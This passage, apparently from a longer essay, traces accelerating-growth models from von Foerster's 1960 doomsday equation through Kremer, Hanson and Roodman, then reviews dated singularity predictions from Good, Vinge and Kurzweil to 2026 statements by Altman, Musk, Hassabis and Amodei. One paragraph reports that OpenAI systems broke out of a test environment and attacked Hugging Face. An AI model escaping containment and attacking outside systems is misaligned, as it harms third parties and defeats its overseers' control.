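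Lorrey's picture also depends on people's foresight keeping up. In the halving series, someone who can always see ten doublings ahead can at first see until 1.4 days before the end of year 4. Ten doublings later, when those 1.4 days remain, they can see until two minutes before the end. The horizon keeps moving ahead of the observer but never passes the end of year 4, so whatever comes after stays hidden even when it is about to happen.

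There is always a limit to how far ahead people can predict, so the length of the unpredictable period depends on how distant that limit is. The period could be defined as starting when a named group of forecasters can no longer do better than guesswork on questions about the world five years ahead, and ending when they can again. It would then have a length in calendar years, though nobody could confirm that it was over until five years after the first successful forecasts were made.

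## Earlier accelerations that slowed down

The best-recorded acceleration that has already slowed is the growth of world population. It sped up for thousands of years, and in 1960 three researchers fitted a hyperbola to the population figures and calculated that the population would reach infinity on a date that has now passed.

### The doomsday equation

Heinz von Foerster, a physicist and cyberneticist, published the calculation in *Science* with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, under the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". In many species, crowding slows population growth because animals compete for food and predators find them more easily. Von Foerster's group thought people might be an exception because they communicate. A larger population can cooperate better against natural hazards, so its growth rate might rise with its size.

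If the growth rate is proportional to population, the number of people added each year is proportional to the square of the population, which gives a hyperbola. The group left the exponent open and fitted it, together with the date, to 24 estimates of world population covering almost two thousand years. The result was

N = (1.79 × 10¹¹) / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is the year. The exponent is almost exactly 1, as in a simple hyperbola, and the date has a margin of error of 5.5 years. The choice of 13 November was a joke about von Foerster's birthday, as Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, explains.

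The group wrote that their great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve, because technology had kept pace with population for a hundred generations. They thought people could prevent this only by cutting the birth rate by about half. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level.

The table compares the formula with rounded estimates of the real population.

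| Year | Population by the formula (billions) | Real population (billions) | Yearly growth by the formula | Real yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1985 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 1993 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.1 | 3.8% | 1.3% |
| 2010 | 11 | 7.0 | 6.0% | 1.2% |
| 2023 | 54 | 8.1 | 29% | 0.9% |

Writers have dated the departure from the curve anywhere between 1960 and 2000, mostly because they use different measures. In UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says that the growth rate peaked in the early 1960s. It was then well above the formula's rate, so the population was pulling ahead of the curve. The real rate fell below the formula's in the mid-1970s, but the population stayed above the curve until about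 1993, the date the historian Alan MacEachern gives. By 2000 the gap was easy to see on a graph, which may be why *End of the world in 2026?* says doomsday was averted around that year.

So an acceleration can end decades before the total falls behind its old curve. In 1987 Umpleby published an article in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (listed in his *Papers on World Population*). The title was correct, although the growth rate had peaked more than twenty years earlier. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds that the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, the halfway point to doomsday. Anyone who watched only the total would have noticed the change about thirty years late.

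### More people, more ideas

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer published an explanation of why population growth might have been hyperbolic. Sandberg summarises the model, which has three assumptions:

1. Output is Y = Y₀(AL)^(1−α), where A is technology, L is population and Y₀ is a constant. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, so if technology stays the same, output per person falls as population rises.
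2. Population grows until output per person is back at subsistence level.
3. Larger populations contain more inventors, and new inventions build on old ones. Technology therefore improves at the rate A′ = B·L·A, where B is a constant.

The first two assumptions fix how many people a given technology can support. If α is ⅓, for example, technology that is 1 per cent better supports about 2 per cent more people. By the third assumption, the growth rate of technology is proportional to population, so the growth rate of population must be too:

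L′ = B·((1 − α)/α)·L².

Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. The regions that started with more people went on to have better technology and denser populations. This is stronger evidence for the model than the fit of one curve, because it compares several separate histories.

The second assumption is the one that failed. According to a comment on *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, people above a certain income stop turning economic progress into more children, and Kremer adjusted his model to allow for this. Better technology then makes people richer without increasing their number, which breaks the feedback loop.

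According to Sandberg, Heylighen thinks the slowdown since the 1970s is compatible with continued acceleration. Parents now have fewer children but invest more in each, so better-educated people could speed up technology even if their numbers stopped growing. This is possible, but income per head in the leading economies has not accelerated as one might then expect. In *1960*, Alexander (2019) argues that the slowdown in population growth cancelled the singularity, though AI might revive it by turning money into researchers.

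### A peak with a width

Yakovenko, a physicist, refitted the population curve with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found several stages. At first, growth was roughly exponential, and the population took about 2,800 years to grow by a factor of 2.7. After about 3000 BCE, growth gradually became faster than exponential. Around 1700, the number of people added per year rose to about four times what the earlier curve would give, and the population then followed a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2030.

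He attributes the change around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and the large-scale use of fossil fuels. Between 1700 and 2000, the amount of carbon dioxide in the air rose almost in proportion to the increase in population. This fits his explanation, although better medicine and farming could have raised the population over the same period.

To prevent the infinity, Yakovenko replaced the hyperbola with

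N(t) = C / √((2030 − t)² + τ²).

Long before 2030, τ makes little difference and the curve is close to a hyperbola. In 2030 the population reaches a finite peak of C/τ, or 8.23 billion people with τ = 32 years, and then falls. Yakovenko gives the peak a width of 2τ, or 64 years, from 1998 to 2062. At those two dates the curve is at about 71 per cent of its maximum.

This is one of the few stated durations for the end of a hyperbolic trend, but it measures how long the population stays near its peak, rather than how long it grows fast. His formula matches recent population totals well, but its percentage growth is fastest in 1998, at about 1.6 per cent a year, while the real rate peaked more than thirty years earlier, at over 2 per cent.

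The predicted population peak already looks doubtful. dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst* reports that the United Nations estimates the current population at about 8.3 billion and forecasts a peak of 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Yakovenko's World Bank figures run slightly lower, but the world is still adding around 70 million people a year. He allows that the decline might come a decade or two later than 2030, but the UN forecast would put it more than fifty years later.

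He explains the cut-off by comparing society to a turbulent fluid, in which a pattern repeats at smaller and smaller scales until it reaches the size at which friction takes over. He thinks the corresponding limit for population is the length of a human life. This resembles Ord's minimum generation time, since children have to grow up before they can have children. But some countries' populations have grown by more than 3 per cent a year, doubling in less than 25 years. The world as a whole slowed down well before reaching that speed, so biology can't have caused the slowdown.

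Yakovenko also discusses an ending proposed by the physicist Sergei Kapitza, in which the number of people added each year peaks and the population then levels off. Yakovenko's formula leads to a decline instead, but both formulas are close to the same hyperbola in the distant past, so the long record before the turn is of little use for choosing between them.

### Hanson's growth modes

The long-run record can be described as a series of exponential growth modes as well as by a smooth hyperbola. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) divides the history of the world economy into hunting, farming and industry, with doubling times of about 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years. Hanson observed that each transition to a new mode took less than one doubling time of the old one.

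If the same held for a transition out of the industrial mode, it would take less than 6.3 years. Farming doubled about 246 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 144 times as fast as farming. A third jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between 9 and 16 days.

The new mode might not last long either. Two million years of hunting contained about nine doublings, and the farming era, counted from 8000 BCE to 1750, contained about eleven. At the new speed, that many doublings would take three to six months. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, points out that a continuing cascade of such revolutions would produce a singularity, even though growth within each mode is only exponential.

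Hanson's observation about transitions is less informative than it seems. Suppose the economy is the sum of an old mode that grows exponentially and a new one that grows much faster. For the new mode to go from 10 to 90 per cent of the total, the ratio of new to old has to grow 81-fold, which takes a little over six doublings. The length of the changeover therefore depends almost entirely on the new mode's doubling time, and it is less than one doubling time of the old mode whenever the new mode is more than about seven times as fast.

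In this simple model, farming takes over from hunting in about 5,800 years and industry from farming in about 40. A growth mode that doubled every 9 to 16 days would take over in two to three and a half months. The real industrial revolution took much longer than 40 years, and Hanson also fitted a more flexible model in which the growth of one mode can depend on the others. The estimate of a few months assumes that the old economy doesn't slow the growth of the new one.

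The 6.3 years is also a problem, because the world economy has never doubled that fast. *Hyperbolic growth*, a post by Christiano, lists doubling times, the shortest of which is 15 years. Hanson's fitted industrial mode only approaches a doubling time of 6.3 years, so on his model the transition to industry may still be incomplete. If we instead use the latest actual doubling, which took from 2000 to 2019 by Roodman's figures, the next transition could last up to 19 years.

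The anthropologist Robert Aunger forecast a transition lasting 20 to 25 years, somewhat longer than either limit based on Hanson's pattern. But such a forecast depends on which past events count as transitions, and lists of them differ.

Two measured transitions are weak evidence for a pattern. A standard rule for small samples (add one to the number of successes and two to the number of trials) gives a 75 per cent chance that the next transition would follow a pattern that the last two followed. This assumes that there will be another transition and that it will be like the others. The data are also poor. Hanson (2000) replaced the economist Brad DeLong's figures for the time before 10,000 BCE because they relied on speculations that were forty years old. Counting the origin of human beings as a third transition would not help much, because nobody can measure how fast the earlier "economy"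 was growing.

### Fitting the economy to a singularity

In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001), Johansen and Sornette looked for a hyperbolic pattern in population and economic growth. They found both consistent with a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. They also reported waves around the trend that became shorter as the date approached. In their account, population, capital and technology can together produce a singularity even if none of them would do so alone.

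Yakovenko shows that such data don't determine a date precisely. Johansen and Sornette fitted the population figures with singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050, and got exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. All three are close to 1, the exponent of a simple hyperbola. A later date with a larger exponent can fit about as well as an earlier date with a smaller one.

Johansen and Sornette took the date to mark the change of regime mentioned earlier. They expected limits on the real system to smooth out the change, and thought that humanity might already have entered it. The slowdown in population growth fits this interpretation. But without a criterion for when the change starts or ends, almost any slowdown within several decades of 2052 would also fit.

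Roodman gave the idea a more careful statistical treatment. He fitted gross world product, the output of the whole world economy, with an equation of the form

growth rate = s·y^B + δ + random shocks,

where y is output, s sets the overall speed, and δ stands for steady influences such as the wearing out of equipment. If B is positive, a larger economy grows faster. Roodman's preferred estimate for B, with data back to 10,000 BCE, is 0.55. If we ignore δ and the shocks, each doubling then takes about 68 per cent as long as the one before, so there is a finite-time singularity.

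The shocks in Roodman's model allow for luck, such as an epidemic that delays an invention by centuries. The model gave a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁹ that output would never explode, and a median explosion year of 2047, although Roodman had hoped the shocks might make an explosion possible rather than inevitable. Most of the historical output figures fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions from earlier figures.

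That tiny probability holds only if the model is right, and Roodman doubts that it is. He knows that infinite output is physically impossible and that income per head in the United States has grown at a steady 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, but he thinks the steady growth needs explaining more than the acceleration does. In the standard models, growth is steady only if the economist assumes a steady outside source. Population growth is the natural candidate, but in the United States it fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s while income growth held steady.

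He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest. Output might rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse if growth destroys something it depends on, such as natural resources. This is a reasonable reading of the model, but it makes 2047 much less useful as a forecast.

Recent growth also counts against an explosion in 2047. If we leave out the shocks, that date with B = 0.55 requires growth of about 6.5 per cent in 2019, and output about 70 per cent higher in 2026 than in 2019. Real growth has been around 3 per cent a year, and output has risen by roughly a fifth. Growth could still speed up later, but output would first have to catch up with the projected curve.

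In Christiano's list, the doubling of world output that ended in the year 1000 took 1,000 years. Later doublings took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. Growth left this accelerating trend after the 15-year doubling ended in 1975. The next doubling took 20 years, and the one after that was taking longer still. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise finds that growth over the last half-century has lagged far behind the long-term acceleration, though it says the older record supports the possibility of much faster growth.

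In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021, first circulated in 2015), the economist William Nordhaus modeled how an economy would behave as it approached a singularity driven by computing. In his model, growth accelerates if information can replace ordinary inputs, because cheaper computing then takes over more and more of production. If information can't replace them, whatever is still scarce limits growth.

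*[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* summarises six tests based on this model. For instance, if a singularity were approaching, productivity growth should be speeding up, but it was slowing down. The share of income going to owners of capital rather than workers should be heading towards 100 per cent. Together, the tests suggested that a singularity would not come before 2100. Nordhaus's general conclusion did not change over six years of revision.

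A participant in a discussion headed *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* objects that the tests could not have detected the kind of singularity that matters. If machines start to improve themselves only after passing some threshold, economic statistics from before the threshold would show no sign of it. The objection holds for a sudden software explosion, which could be well under way before it affected national productivity. Nordhaus's tests are better suited to detecting a gradual takeover of production by computers. They suggest that no such takeover was far advanced when he collected his data, but the date of 2100 depends on existing trends continuing.

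### Whether the industrial revolution was a singularity

In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi writes that the singularity has already happened. He identifies it with the industrial revolution, or the long nineteenth century, and says it was "over by the close of 1918".

He lists the usual signs of a singularity. Technology grew exponentially, but even geniuses could not predict where it would lead. It transformed people's surroundings, ways of thinking and social organisation, and removed ancient limits of distance and time. People came to accept being joined to machines. Markets and bureaucracies formed vast, expanding networks for processing information and controlling behaviour.

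Shalizi's list fits several of the meanings set out earlier, including a phase transition and a horizon for prediction. It also fits Kurzweil's definition, since the change was fast by earlier standards and permanently transformed human life. It does not fit Vinge's or Good's idea, because nobody built a mind more intelligent than a human being. Shalizi says that the new networks are not intelligent in the way we experience intelligence.

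The year 1918 is hard to defend as the end of fast growth. On Christiano's figures, world output took 40 years to double both before and after 1900, and the two fastest doublings came between 1940 and 1975. DeLong's dates differ from Shalizi's. He dates the first stage, which opened up the possibilities, to 1750–1870, and the second, which set the patterns of life, to 1870–2010.

When the acceleration ended depends on what one measures. In the United States, income per head stopped accelerating around 1820 and has grown at much the same rate since. World output kept accelerating until about 1975, as industry spread and populations grew. If the fast period means the time in which world output doubles at least once a century, it began in the eighteenth or nineteenth century and is still going on.

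*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) argues that no past transition was a strict singularity, because new norms and institutions eventually made each disruption governable. For industry, these included factory laws, trade unions and public insurance. A period can end in this sense, by becoming governable, while growth stays fast. But countries reached that stage generations apart, and some problems of industry, such as carbon emissions, are still not under control.

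AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* discusses why it matters whether the revolution broke from earlier trends. If it began a new growth mode, that mode could continue for a long time and then give way to a much faster one. If it was part of one smooth acceleration, it had no clear beginning, and the slowdown since 1975 is the more surprising event.

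People living through the industrial revolution noticed it. Friedrich Engels wrote about an "industrial revolution" in England in 1845. They were much worse at judging when it would end. In 1848 John Stuart Mill thought that the richest countries were always close to the point where growth stops, and in 1865 William Stanley Jevons warned that the rising cost of coal would end Britain's progress. World output was then only beginning its first 40-year doubling.

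Mill and Jevons also had no national income statistics, which governments began to produce regularly only in the twentieth century. Such figures would have helped them detect a slowdown, but only after a delay. Someone who tracked the economy by its doublings could not have known in 1975 that the 15-year doubling was the fastest until about 1990, when the next doubling was still incomplete after 15 years. If doublings took a week, the same check would take about a week, provided someone measured output that often.

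## Predictions made under the name, from Vinge to 2026

Mill and Jevons tried to forecast the end of a fast period that had already begun. People who predict a technological singularity have nearly always forecast when it would begin, and they have not all meant the same event.

### The end of the human era

Good made one of the earliest forecasts. In his 1965 article, he thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

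In March 1993, Vinge told a NASA symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended". The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. A forecaster can repeat "within thirty years" every year and never be proved wrong, so Vinge added fixed dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, but the later of his two dates has not yet passed.

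It may be hard to tell whether Vinge was right, because he gave no test. Good's definition requires a machine that far surpasses people in all intellectual activities. Vinge also counted networks that "wake up", people linked closely to computers, and biologically improved brains. He thought someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test, so it is unclear when a person working with a computer would become superhuman.

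Vinge predicted several signs that the singularity was approaching. Automation would take over higher and higher levels of work, radical ideas would become commonplace sooner, and the idea of the singularity would itself become common. The last prediction has largely come true, though an idea can also become common because people promote it.

Vinge also predicted that if the singularity were not going to happen, hardware improvements would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work. This would look like a golden age, but it would also be "an end of progress". Processor clock speeds did stop rising in the mid-2000s, but total computing power kept growing because manufacturers combined more processors in parallel.

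One forecast Vinge reports has probably come true. Most participants at the 1992 workshop agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. The largest supercomputers now do about 10¹⁸ operations a second, more than most estimates for the brain. Matching the brain's hardware did not immediately produce a superhuman mind, and Vinge had warned that the software would probably take longer.

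Vinge said more than most later writers about how long the change would take. He asked what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the first superhuman machine, and answered that we would be in the "Post-Human era". He thought that people might become extinct, and that nobody could prevent the change because anyone who held back would lose to a competitor.

### A welcome merger

Kurzweil presented the singularity as something to look forward to. In his 2005 book, he predicted that AI would reach human level around 2029 and that people and computers would essentially merge around 2045 (summarised in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). In Kurzweil's account, we become part of the machines that, in Vinge's, replace us as the leading minds on Earth.

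The 2029 date has a formal test. In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029, under rules that include two-hour interviews by human judges. Even if a machine passes, people could still disagree over whether it has reached human level in general.

The 2045 date is harder to check. In the 2005 book, Kurzweil expected the machine intelligence created in that year to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence at the time of writing. He based the figure on computing power, which people can measure, but a billion times as much computing need not produce a billion times as much intelligence. The merger can't be tested because Kurzweil does not specify how close the connection between people and computers must become, and many people already rely on computers for much of their memory.

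### A research subject

According to Chalmers, Yudkowsky predicted in 1996 that a singularity would come by 2021. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later focused on how to make an intelligence explosion safe. In 2013 the institute dropped the word "singularity" and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Chalmers brought the subject to a wider philosophical audience with *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He argued that human-level AI would arrive within centuries, followed by AI above the human level and then AI far above it, unless something such as a disaster or a deliberate decision intervened. He would have been surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but thought it more likely than not before 2100. Kurzweil had based his dates on hardware trends, but Chalmers doubted that these trends were a good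 guide because he thought software was the bigger obstacle.

Researchers then mostly asked what would happen if machines could do research, rather than when they would be able to. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from technology, reports a 2023 survey of machine learning researchers. In the survey, 53 per cent of respondents thought it at least 50 per cent likely that, once AI has automated most research and development, a feedback loop would make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. This prediction has no calendar deadline, because the five years start only after that automation.

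### Executives who say it has begun

Earlier predictions had put the singularity in the future, but in June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, opened *The Gentle Singularity* with the words "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He expected the change to feel manageable because people quickly get used to each new wonder. He predicted that in the 2030s people would still love their families and swim in lakes, but intelligence and energy would become extremely abundant.

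Altman also calls progress "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. This is close to Kelly's objection to Kurzweil, and it is hard to see where on such a curve a takeoff could start. An event horizon, by contrast, is a definite boundary. Altman could reply that someone falling into a very large black hole would notice nothing unusual while crossing its horizon, but then he could not know from what he sees around him that we have crossed it.

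Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, went further in January 2026, saying that "we have entered the technological singularity" and comparing it to an event horizon, a point of no return (quoted in LaPresse, 2026). According to Electrek (2026), he also called 2026 "the year of the Singularity". Yet in early February, Ma (2026) reported that Musk saw a social network for AI agents as the singularity's beginning.

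At Davos that January, Musk said AI might be smarter than any human by the end of 2026, and by the end of 2027 at the latest, according to The Star's *Elon Musk says ‘singularity’ is here* (2026). His record gives little reason for confidence, since in 2024 he predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can, by 2025.

In July 2026, Altman said on a podcast that "We are now, like, in the singularity". Earlier that month, OpenAI systems had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about the attack and other advances. Brian Jackson, an analyst whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, did not accept the attack as proof. He said that a singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. These systems, he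 said, were pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

Altman and Musk also set a lower standard than Good, whose machine had to surpass people in all intellectual work. In 2025 Altman called existing systems smarter than people "in many ways", and Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes Musk saying that AI is "already superhuman at many things". Axios also reported that people still chose the research goals and checked the results.

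Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was more cautious in May 2026, when he said that we were in the "foothills of the singularity". He told Semafor that he took "singularity" to mean "the era that we're in". By that definition it has already begun, although "foothills" suggests that it is still ahead. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he expects AGI around 2030, possibly in 2029, and admits that he chose "a little bit provocative" terms to make governments and economists prepare.

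In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to these announcements and complains that, as far as he knows, none of the executives has defined the word "singularity". This is a little unfair to Hassabis, and to Musk, who had at least described a moment when AI surpasses human intelligence. Marcus then tries several definitions and finds that AI in 2026 meets none of them. For example, we have not merged with machines, and we can still switch them off.

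Some of Marcus's evidence is irrelevant. He mentions companies that are rehiring staff they had expected AI to replace, but that could also happen early in an intelligence explosion, before it affected those companies. His use of Good's definition is better. He had made a bet involving ten things AI should be able to do if it were as good as the best people, and by his count it could do at most two.

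### Fast change under other names

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the term "the AI exponential", according to Axios. He uses it in the title of *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who takes a day to say hello to another tree. The term fits a claim about speed without committing Amodei to a special date or an end.

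In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to improve AI more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports Amodei's view that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, is "starting to happen" but not yet fully autonomous. He sees much the same developments as Altman and Musk, but treats their speed as a choice. Vinge, by contrast, had written that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", whatever governments did. In a sequel dated November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei rejects the idea that the probability of disaster is fixed.

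Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without people. It says that "We are not there yet" and that this outcome is not inevitable. In *Import AI 455*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) estimates a more than 60 per cent chance that, by the end of 2028, there will be a system that could plausibly build its own successor without people.

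Clark also co-wrote a paper with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and others, published on 28 September 2026. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises it. An intelligence explosion could compress years of AI progress into "months or less", because companies can copy AI systems and so add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand who work on the most advanced AI today. The authors think preliminary evidence points to feedback strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate.

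The paper treats all this as something that could happen but hasn't yet. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), it calls for governments to have emergency plans ready before an intelligence explosion begins. The paper also accepts that limits on hardware, incomplete automation or diminishing returns could halt or prevent one. Olson's (2026) summary, in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, was that some of AI's top minds thought we weren't ready.

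OpenAI's chief executive says that we are in the singularity, while its chief scientist, writing in a personal capacity, asks people to prepare for an intelligence explosion that may never come. These statements are compatible if "singularity" now means a period of rapid AI progress, but they conflict if it means the intelligence explosion that the Singularity Institute studied.

It may be hard to tell which of them describes the world better. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* finds no consensus among experts on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or level off. Experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data may not settle their disagreement.

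### How the predictions have done

| Who and when | Prediction | By | Can anyone check it? | How it stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not | 2000 | Yes | Missed |
| Workshop majority, 1992 | Computers match the brain's raw power | 2002–2032 | Only with an agreed figure for the brain | Met on most estimates |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | Partly; he gave no test | Open |
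| Yudkowsky, 1996 | A singularity | 2021 | Partly | Missed |
| Kurzweil, 2005 and 2024 | Human-level AI | 2029 | Yes, for the Turing test bet | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 and 2024 | People and computers merge | 2045 | Hardly; no test for a merger | Open |
| Chalmers, 2010 | Human-level AI would be a surprise this early | 2040 | Only with an agreed test | Open |
| Musk, 2024 | AGI | 2025 | Only with an agreed test | Missed |
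| Altman, 2025 | AI that finds new insights, as likely | 2026 | Yes, with some judgement | Met, by OpenAI's account |
| Altman, 2025 | Robots that do real-world tasks, as possible | 2027 | Hardly; he names no tasks | Open |
| Musk, 2026 | AI smarter than any human | End of 2026, or 2027 | Only with an agreed test | Open |
| Clark, 2026 | AI that could build its successor alone, over 60% likely | End of 2028 | Partly; "could plausibly" leaves room for argument | Open |
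| Hassabis, 2026 | AGI | About 2030 | Only with an agreed test | Open |
| Marcus, 2026 | No singularity | End of the decade | Partly; he doubts there will be a single moment | Open |
| Musk and Altman, 2026 | We are in the singularity | Now | No | Nothing to settle it |

The entry for Altman's prediction of new insights relies on OpenAI's claim, reported by Axios, that its Astra model solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

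All three failed predictions set dates that were too early. This doesn't imply that the open predictions are too early, since a forecast with a later date has had less time to fail. Kurzweil deserves some credit for keeping his dates for almost twenty years, whereas Musk moved his by a year or more when the first one passed. Most of the open deadlines fall between the end of 2026 and 2030, so the table will soon be much more informative if people can agree on what counts as AGI.

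Unlike the predictions in the other rows, the last row's claim that "we are in the singularity" has no date by which it could fail. Anyone who doubts it has to argue about the definition of the singularity.

### The rapture of the nerds

Critics have long suspected that the idea is religious hope in technical language. A character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) calls the singularity "the Rapture for nerds", and "the rapture of the nerds" became a standard insult. The Rapture is a Christian belief that God will carry the faithful up to heaven at the end of the world.

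Two science-fiction writers raised the same worry in Hanson's 1998 discussion. David Brin placed the singularity in a long tradition of hopes for transcendence, first through prayer or moral discipline and later through science and technology. His examples included Marxism, eugenics, and the nuclear enthusiasts of the 1950s who promised energy too cheap to meter. He thought such dreams often came with contempt for existing society and a belief in salvation outside it. Altman repeated the nuclear enthusiasts' phrase in his 2025 essay, which promises "Intelligence too cheap to meter".

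Damien Broderick, who called the singularity "the Spike", reported that a number of scientists expected it around 2050 or perhaps as early as 2020, though he thought nobody could yet date it reliably. He called the idea "a profoundly suspect suggestion", because people had heard similar things in prophecies of the end times, and he regretted that the dates were close to those of the superstitious. He also quoted Sandberg's worry that discussion of the version in which we become something unknowable tends to stop at "we cannot predict anything", much as a believer might stop at "it is the will of God".

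Both writers nevertheless took the singularity seriously. Broderick wanted hard thinking instead of reverence. Brin considered a singularity very likely, partly because the alternative was "simply too awful to accept". He feared that weapons of mass destruction were spreading so quickly that only a rapid growth in wisdom could save us. That may be a good reason to want a singularity, but it does not make one more likely, and Brin had just warned against this kind of thinking.

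The usual reply is that a claim's resemblance to a myth is no evidence against it. People told stories about flying men long before aircraft existed, and those stories had no bearing on whether an aircraft could fly. Whether the halving series is correct depends on its premises about research and hardware, not on its supporters' hopes.

I think the reply succeeds for the arguments but not for the dates. If people believe in a singularity partly because they want one, the number of believers is weak evidence, and so is a date chosen by feel. One version of the suspicion is that forecasters put the event just within their own expected lifetimes. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for this pattern in a collection of dated AI predictions and did not find it. But over a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made.

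Executives may have motives other than hope. Marcus says that outlandish claims are practically part of a chief executive's job, and Hassabis wanted to provoke. We should therefore discount their word but still look at any evidence they publish.

### How long, and what comes next

Few of these people said how long the fast period would last.

| Who | Term | Stated length | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
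| Vinge | The Singularity | Days to a couple of months, for the changeover | The Post-Human era |
| Kurzweil | The Singularity | None; 16 years from human-level AI to the merger | Intelligence spreads through the universe |
| Altman | The singularity | None | Abundance, with familiar daily lives |
| Musk | The Singularity | Three to seven years, in one summary | Abundance |
| Hassabis | The singularity, or "the era that we're in" | 10 or 15 years, for a "shakeout" | A "renaissance" |
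| Amodei | The AI exponential | None | Cures for most major diseases, faster economic growth |
| The paper of September 2026 | Intelligence explosion | None; years of progress in months or less | Superintelligent systems, with large benefits and extreme risks |

Several of these entries are weaker than they look. Musk's three to seven years come from Stellar Moments' *Elon Musk on AGI, the Singularity* (2026), a summary of the January podcast. They describe the years in which AGI arrives, with no sign that change would slow down afterwards. Hassabis's shakeout appears in the headline of Lichtenberg (2026), *Google’s Nobel-winning AI leader sees a ‘renaissance’ ahead*. A shakeout is a period of adjustment, which could end while technology was still advancing rapidly.

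Hassabis has also compared AI to the industrial revolution, saying at an event described by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that AGI could have ten times the impact, "10 times faster". How long that would take depends on the dates chosen for the industrial revolution. On DeLong's dates, the first stage took 120 years and both stages together took 260, so the AI version would take 12 or 26 years.

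A rate of progress is even easier to mistake for the length of the period. The survey's five years are the time progress would take to speed up, and the September paper does not say that the explosion would stop after "months or less". The century of progress that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is also not a forecast of how long the explosion would last.

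Vinge came closest to giving a duration, but he meant the time from the first superhuman machine to a world that people no longer dominate. He never said that progress would then slow down. No one in the table names a measurement that would show the fast period was over.

Proposals to slow AI down make this omission matter more. The September paper suggests that governments might set a speed limit on the growth of AI capabilities. If an explosion would otherwise produce five years' progress in six months, a limit of twice the normal pace would stretch that progress over two and a half years. The limit would make the fast period five times as long if double speed counts as fast, and would prevent it otherwise.
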